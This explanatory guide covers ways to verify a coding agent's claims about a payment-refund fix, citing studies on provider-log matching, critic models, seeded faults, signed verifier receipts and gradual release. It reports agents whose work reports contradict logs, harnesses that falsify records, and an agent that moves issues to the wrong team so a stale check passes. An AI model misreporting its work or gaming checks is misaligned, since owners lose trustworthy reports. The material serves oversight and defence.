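The agent's record can show that a test ran against a fake provider, but engineers can learn how the real provider responds to a slow refund only by testing it. Several checks do this on the deployed system or a close copy of it, without relying on the agent's account. The quickest takes a few minutes, and the slowest can take weeks.

### Matching requests to the provider's log

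Suppose the shop's owner chooses a random marker, such as `chk-7f3a`, before the session and tells the agent to put it in the reference field of every test request. The agent later reports that it sent three refund requests to the provider's test service. The owner then searches the provider's log for the marker. If no entries match, the requests probably went to a fake.

The log should come from the provider, because the shop's database shows only what the shop's software recorded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that the observation confirming a claim should come from the system that holds the state in question.

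Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the two records in both directions. A request that appears only in the agent's list may never have arrived, and if one appears only in the provider's log, either the agent left it out or other software sent it. The owner could discover this way that the client library resends requests, since the provider would have two entries where the agent listed one.

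A missing record can leave a question undecided. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three e-mails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account, so the auditor leaves the question open. Likewise, if the agent left out the marker or the provider has deleted its log, the owner should treat the claim as undecided rather than false.

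The agent harness's own log is a poor substitute for the provider's, even with protection against tampering. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness falsify its record in 28 runs, either by omitting a reply from the model or by adding a sentence the model never wrote. The harness kept a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so later edits show up. The chain passed verification all 28 times because it protects whatever the harness wrote, true or false. In a separate test, a log kept outside the harness exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

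Records can also be incomplete without tampering. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of another harness, SWE-agent, and in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 its record was missing tool calls the model had made.

A matching entry proves only that a request arrived. The provider may have refused it, so the owner should also read the response and count the payouts. *AgentSWE* similarly notes that when an agent edits files, a "completed" log entry does not show that the files ended up as intended. The paper compared what such agents said with the logs, the stored data and the output, and found a contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working agent.

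Some services keep no log that a customer can search. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it receives from an agent, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The agent could not forge these receipts because it would not have the service's key. However, a request that the agent never sent would leave no receipt, a dishonest service could sign a false receipt, and services currently have little reason to issue them.

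### Comparing versions and settings

A request may reach the real provider from code that customers will never use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* therefore advises reviewers to check that the evidence covers the intended environment and version before they act on an important claim. At the shop, this could be a short comparison:

| | Tested | Deployed | What the difference could cause |
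|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | `4e1c` | `4e1c` | None |
| Client library | 5.2 | 5.1 | The older library may resend requests |
| Key permissions | Create and look up refunds | Create refunds | The lookup after a slow refund fails |
| Time limit for a reply | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | The deployed service gives up on refunds that the test waited for |

The owner should read the deployed values from the running service, because a settings file may have changed since the service last started.

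Two copies of the same code version can still differ. Git, which most projects use to track versions, can ignore chosen files, and its version identifiers do not cover them. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for exchanging evidence between agents, gives the example of an ignored `conftest.py`, a file that the testing program pytest loads automatically. At the shop, this file could replace the real provider with a fake in every test. Under the remedy planned in *PCM*, a separate program would copy the named version into a new folder that the agent cannot change, and run the tests there.

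Software can also track which results are out of date. *Assay* (2026), a system for storing evidence about AI-written code, attaches to each claim a hash of the program files it covers. When those files change, the claim becomes stale and somebody has to run the check again. This would catch an agent that tests one draft and delivers another. The system would miss a change at the provider because the shop's files would stay the same, so the date of each check matters too.

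### Repeating the key case as a user

Once the versions match, the owner can repeat the important case through the page customers use. The owner requests a refund on a staging copy connected to the provider's test service, using a card number that triggers a slow response, then counts the payouts on the provider's website.

Testing through the page covers parts of the system that a direct test of the refund function leaves out. For example, a customer who sees nothing happen may press the button again. The page then sends a second claim, and the customer gets two refunds even if the function handles each claim correctly.

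One small refund on the live system would then confirm that the deployed version, its key and its settings work together, even if the bank responds quickly.

### A separate critic

An agent can do some of this work itself if the harness requires it to. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting agents to check their work. It tested each with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts planned per task.

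Without any of these measures, the agents seldom checked an edit before making the next one. On Terminal-Bench, a recognised checking command followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent made an edit, depending on the model. Including checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3% to 16.5%. These figures somewhat understate how often agents checked their edits, because an agent that makes five edits and then tests them all is counted as having checked only one, and the researchers' program may not have recognised every check.

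The designs fall into four groups. The first told the agent at the start to run its work and read the output. The second sent it reminders while it worked. The third, called completion gates, sent it back when it tried to finish. A few of these gates told the agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, whether or not anything was wrong. The fourth gave the work to a critic, a separate low-cost model that could run its own checks in the live sandbox. All four critic designs showed the critic the task and the agent's changes, and two also showed it the agent's full session. The critic returned its findings to the agent, which then revised the work.

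Without any of these measures, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost relative to no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
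| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times for most gates that reject the work |
| Separate critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The critic was clearly the best option on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, the best gate did almost as well, and the critic's main advantage was its lower cost. Results varied widely by model. One critic design improved Qwen3.7-Max by 19 points on Terminal-Bench but made Kimi-K2.7-Code slightly worse. Using four critics instead of one raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.8% and increased total cost by about a third.

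In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL into Python, and the two versions matched in every comparison the agent ran. The critic tried a payment larger than the account's balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version leaves out, which broke the file's format. The agent fixed this and passed the benchmark's tests.

Zhang and colleagues tell the critic to run the finished work through its users' interface and to calculate the expected result from the task description. They forbid it to reimplement the agent's logic because "that proves YOUR call, not the deliverable". A critic that wrote its own refund function and saw it pay once would have tested that function, not the shop's. The critic also must not change the work it is judging. If it cannot run the decisive check, it must report the requirement as unverified.

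Asking an agent to recheck its work can cause damage. In one run, an agent that had set up a website retested it by publishing trial content. It failed the task after leaving that content on the site, where customers would have seen it if the site had been live.

The critic worked in the same benchmark sandbox as the agent, not on a deployed system, and the benchmark's own tests decided whether the task succeeded. If the shop's sandbox contained only the fake provider, the critic could question the agent's assumption about slow refunds but could not check it. For that, it would need the same access to the provider's test service as the developer.

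### Seeding faults to test the check

A check that always passes looks the same as a good check of correct code. Seeded faults can tell them apart. At the shop, the developer would do this on a staging copy connected to the provider's test service, with a small program in between that can delay or alter replies:

1. Run the agent's check on the unchanged copy, where it should pass.
2. Add one fault at a boundary. The library might resend a request, the key might lose its permission to look up refunds, or the provider might return "completed" where it used to return "refunded".
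3. Run the check again, note whether it fails, and remove the fault.
4. Repeat with other faults.

Suppose the developer seeds ten boundary faults and the check notices none. Let *r* be the share of such faults that it would catch. The chance of missing all ten is (1 − r)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.26. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the check would catch at most about 26% of faults like these. If it notices all ten, the same reasoning uses r¹⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.74:

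| Seeded faults noticed | One-sided 95% limit on the share caught |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | At most 26% |
| 7 of 10 | At least 39% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 30 of 30 | At least 90% |

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026), a case study of one developer's system for running coding agents, gives 69% as the lower limit on the success rate after ten successes out of ten. This limit is two-sided, so it allows 2.5% for error at each end, while the one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at one end.

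The agent's 24 tests would detect none of these ten faults because they run neither the client library nor the provider's service. The true share of such faults they detect is therefore zero, well below the statistical limit. If one change in ten had a boundary fault, passing a check that catches 74% of such faults and raises no false alarms would lower the probability of one from 10% to about 3%.

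All of these limits assume that the seeded faults are like a random sample of the faults that will occur. The developer would learn little about missing permissions from seeding ten versions of the same resending fault. The shop's old bugs are a good source, and the developer can start by putting back the "pending" response that caused the double refunds.

Researchers measure how closely seeded faults resemble real bugs by comparing them with known ones. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes one measure: whether the tests that expose a real bug also detect the seeded faults. If the test that catches the original double refund doesn't detect a seeded fault, that fault may represent a different kind of problem.

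The first step, running the check on a correct system, is just as important. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 291 written requirements, each with a correct implementation, and asked them to write checks. They then ran every check on a version that had been deliberately changed to violate the requirement in a way the project's existing tests had missed. The agents' checks detected the violation in 65% to 82% of tasks, but in 15% to 27% they also rejected a correct version. Many of the checks depended on implementation details that the requirement never mentioned.

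Seeing faulty code made the agents' checks worse. Zhong and colleagues showed agents the version with the violation without telling them it contained one. Claude Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33% on 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell only from 83% to 78%, but its checks rejected the correct version far more often than before. Someone other than the agent should therefore plant the faults, and only after the agent has finished its check.

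A good score on seeded faults does not show that the current code is correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from correct code, scores on seeded faults helped predict which model's tests would catch real bugs. The method did not apply when the code might already be wrong, because it starts from tests that pass, and a test that found the existing bug would fail. The developer at the shop therefore first needs evidence that the staging copy handles the slow refund correctly.

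Seeding faults can still reveal gaps in testing that coverage doesn't show. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes how the company used language models to write seeded faults. About half of the new tests ran no additional lines of code but caught faults that every existing test had missed.

### Signed receipts from a separate verifier

An owner who accepts dozens of changes a week cannot repeat all this by hand. In Hua's system, a verifier on a separate host runs the checks and signs a receipt for the result. The agent never holds the signing key, so it cannot write a valid receipt itself.

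Each receipt binds together the repository, an identifier for the task, the version of the code the agent started from, the code that the verifier checked, and the environment in which it ran. The last two appear as digests, short codes that change whenever the contents do. A receipt expires after an hour at most. Hua tried submitting several kinds of bad receipt, and the verifier rejected all of them:

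| Submission | What it would mean at the shop |
|---|---|
| An altered receipt, or one signed with the wrong key | The agent changes "not passed" to "passed" |
| An expired receipt | The agent submits yesterday's result |
| A receipt for another task, starting version or environment | A pass for the e-mail service accompanies the refund fix |
| A receipt for code that has since changed | The agent edits the refund service after the check |

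The verifier also rejected a placeholder environment digest. It marked a deliberately broken change as not passed, and accepted the change after it was repaired.

Hua lists several limits. These trials show that the rejection rules work, but no data from regular use shows that fewer bad changes get through. No trial had an agent try to break into the verifier. Code is checked and published on the same virtual machine under the same user account, and the scheduling program holds an administrator's key, so anyone who gained that access could bypass the verifier. It is also unclear whether a receipt identifies which checks ran. If it does not, a receipt issued under old, weaker rules could pass as current until it expires.

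A receipt is only as reliable as the check it is based on. If the verifier ran the agent's 24 tests against the fake provider, it would sign a valid receipt even though the deployed service would still refund customers twice.

### Checks that go out of date

Automatic checks can also become wrong when the requirement changes. Suppose a script approves a refund for a product only if the customer receives the full £20. The shop then starts charging a £2 return fee. The script will reject a correct refund of £18, and an agent that receives only the message "not accepted" may send the customer another £2.

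In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) found real examples of this. They had two DeepSeek models write acceptance rules, which are programs that decide whether an agent has finished a task, for web services such as the project tracker Linear. They then kept each rule fixed and changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result. One instruction asked the agent to keep the initial status of a garden plot. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the rule, so the rule checked for that word. When the plot started as "Dormant", the rule rejected agents that left the status unchanged and accepted those that changed it to "Active".

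Most rules still worked after such changes. Of the rules that had made no errors on the original data, 83 of the 89 written by one model and 80 of the 83 written by the other also made none on the new data. The few bad rules did a lot of harm when they controlled an agent's work. In 44 cases, each with two starting points, a rule was used to approve or reject the agent's work. When the rule made no errors on the new data, the agent delivered the right result from both starting points in 32 of 33 cases. When the rule made an error, the agent delivered the right result from both in only one of 11.

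In one of the failures, an agent correctly assigned two issues to the current Backend team. The rule still checked for the old team, so the work failed. The agent then moved both issues to the old team, and the work passed.

When agents started from partly completed tasks, asking them to finish the request without using a rule led to correct results in 42 of 44 attempts, compared with 33 when a rule was used. The rejection messages gave no reasons, and including them might have improved the results with a rule. The results come from only two models, and the comparison between good and bad rules was exploratory.

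The shop's script should read the price and fee from the current order instead of storing £20. Whenever the refund policy changes, someone should test the script on a few refunds whose correct outcome is known. Each rejection should also include the expected and actual amounts, so that a person can see when the rule itself is wrong.

### Gradual release and monitoring

The last check is to give the new version to a small share of users and watch what happens. CrowdStrike adopted this practice after its July 2024 outage. A first stage covering 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers would still have crashed about 85,000, so the company has to test on its own machines first.

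Many faults are harder to notice than crashes. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, for example, led only to vague complaints at first. The shop should therefore watch the provider's records for the specific harm it fears, two payouts for one claim. If the agent's check works on any refund, not only on prepared examples, it can run on real refunds too. Zhong and colleagues separated checks from test inputs partly for this reason.

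The first stage also has to last long enough for the fault to have a chance to appear. Suppose banks are slow to process one refund in 500. The new version would need to handle about 1,500 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slow response. If the shop handles 200 refunds a day and sends 10% of them to the new version, that will take about 75 days, so a first week without failures would be very weak evidence that the new version works.

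Counting "pending" responses as well as double refunds solves part of this problem, because the owner can then see whether the case the new code was written for has occurred. The shop could also start with customers of a bank that is often slow. Limiting the first stage to refunds of £20 or less would cap the possible loss from duplicates at £400 a day, assuming each refund repeats at most once. The owner should be able to switch back to the old version within minutes. Switching back will not recover money already sent, though, and the old version also has the double-refund fault.

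### Small changes and risky ones

The number of edited lines is a poor guide to how much checking a change needs. A new time limit for the payment provider may be a single line, while a redesign of the help pages may be thousands. What matters more is whether the change crosses a boundary that the tests replaced, and whether the shop could undo a mistake:

| Change | Suitable checks |
|---|---|
| New wording in a refund e-mail | Compare versions and look at one e-mail |
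| A different way of rounding amounts inside the service | Run tests with stand-ins, compare versions and make one refund through the customer's page |
| A new way of looking up past refunds, with no power to create them | Add log matching and a separate critic with access to the provider's test service |
| A new response to slow refunds | Add seeded boundary faults and a gradual release with a limit on the amount |

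Signed receipts become worthwhile when agents submit too many changes for anyone to review them all. For a single change to the refund service, running one slow refund on the provider's test service is a better use of the owner's time.
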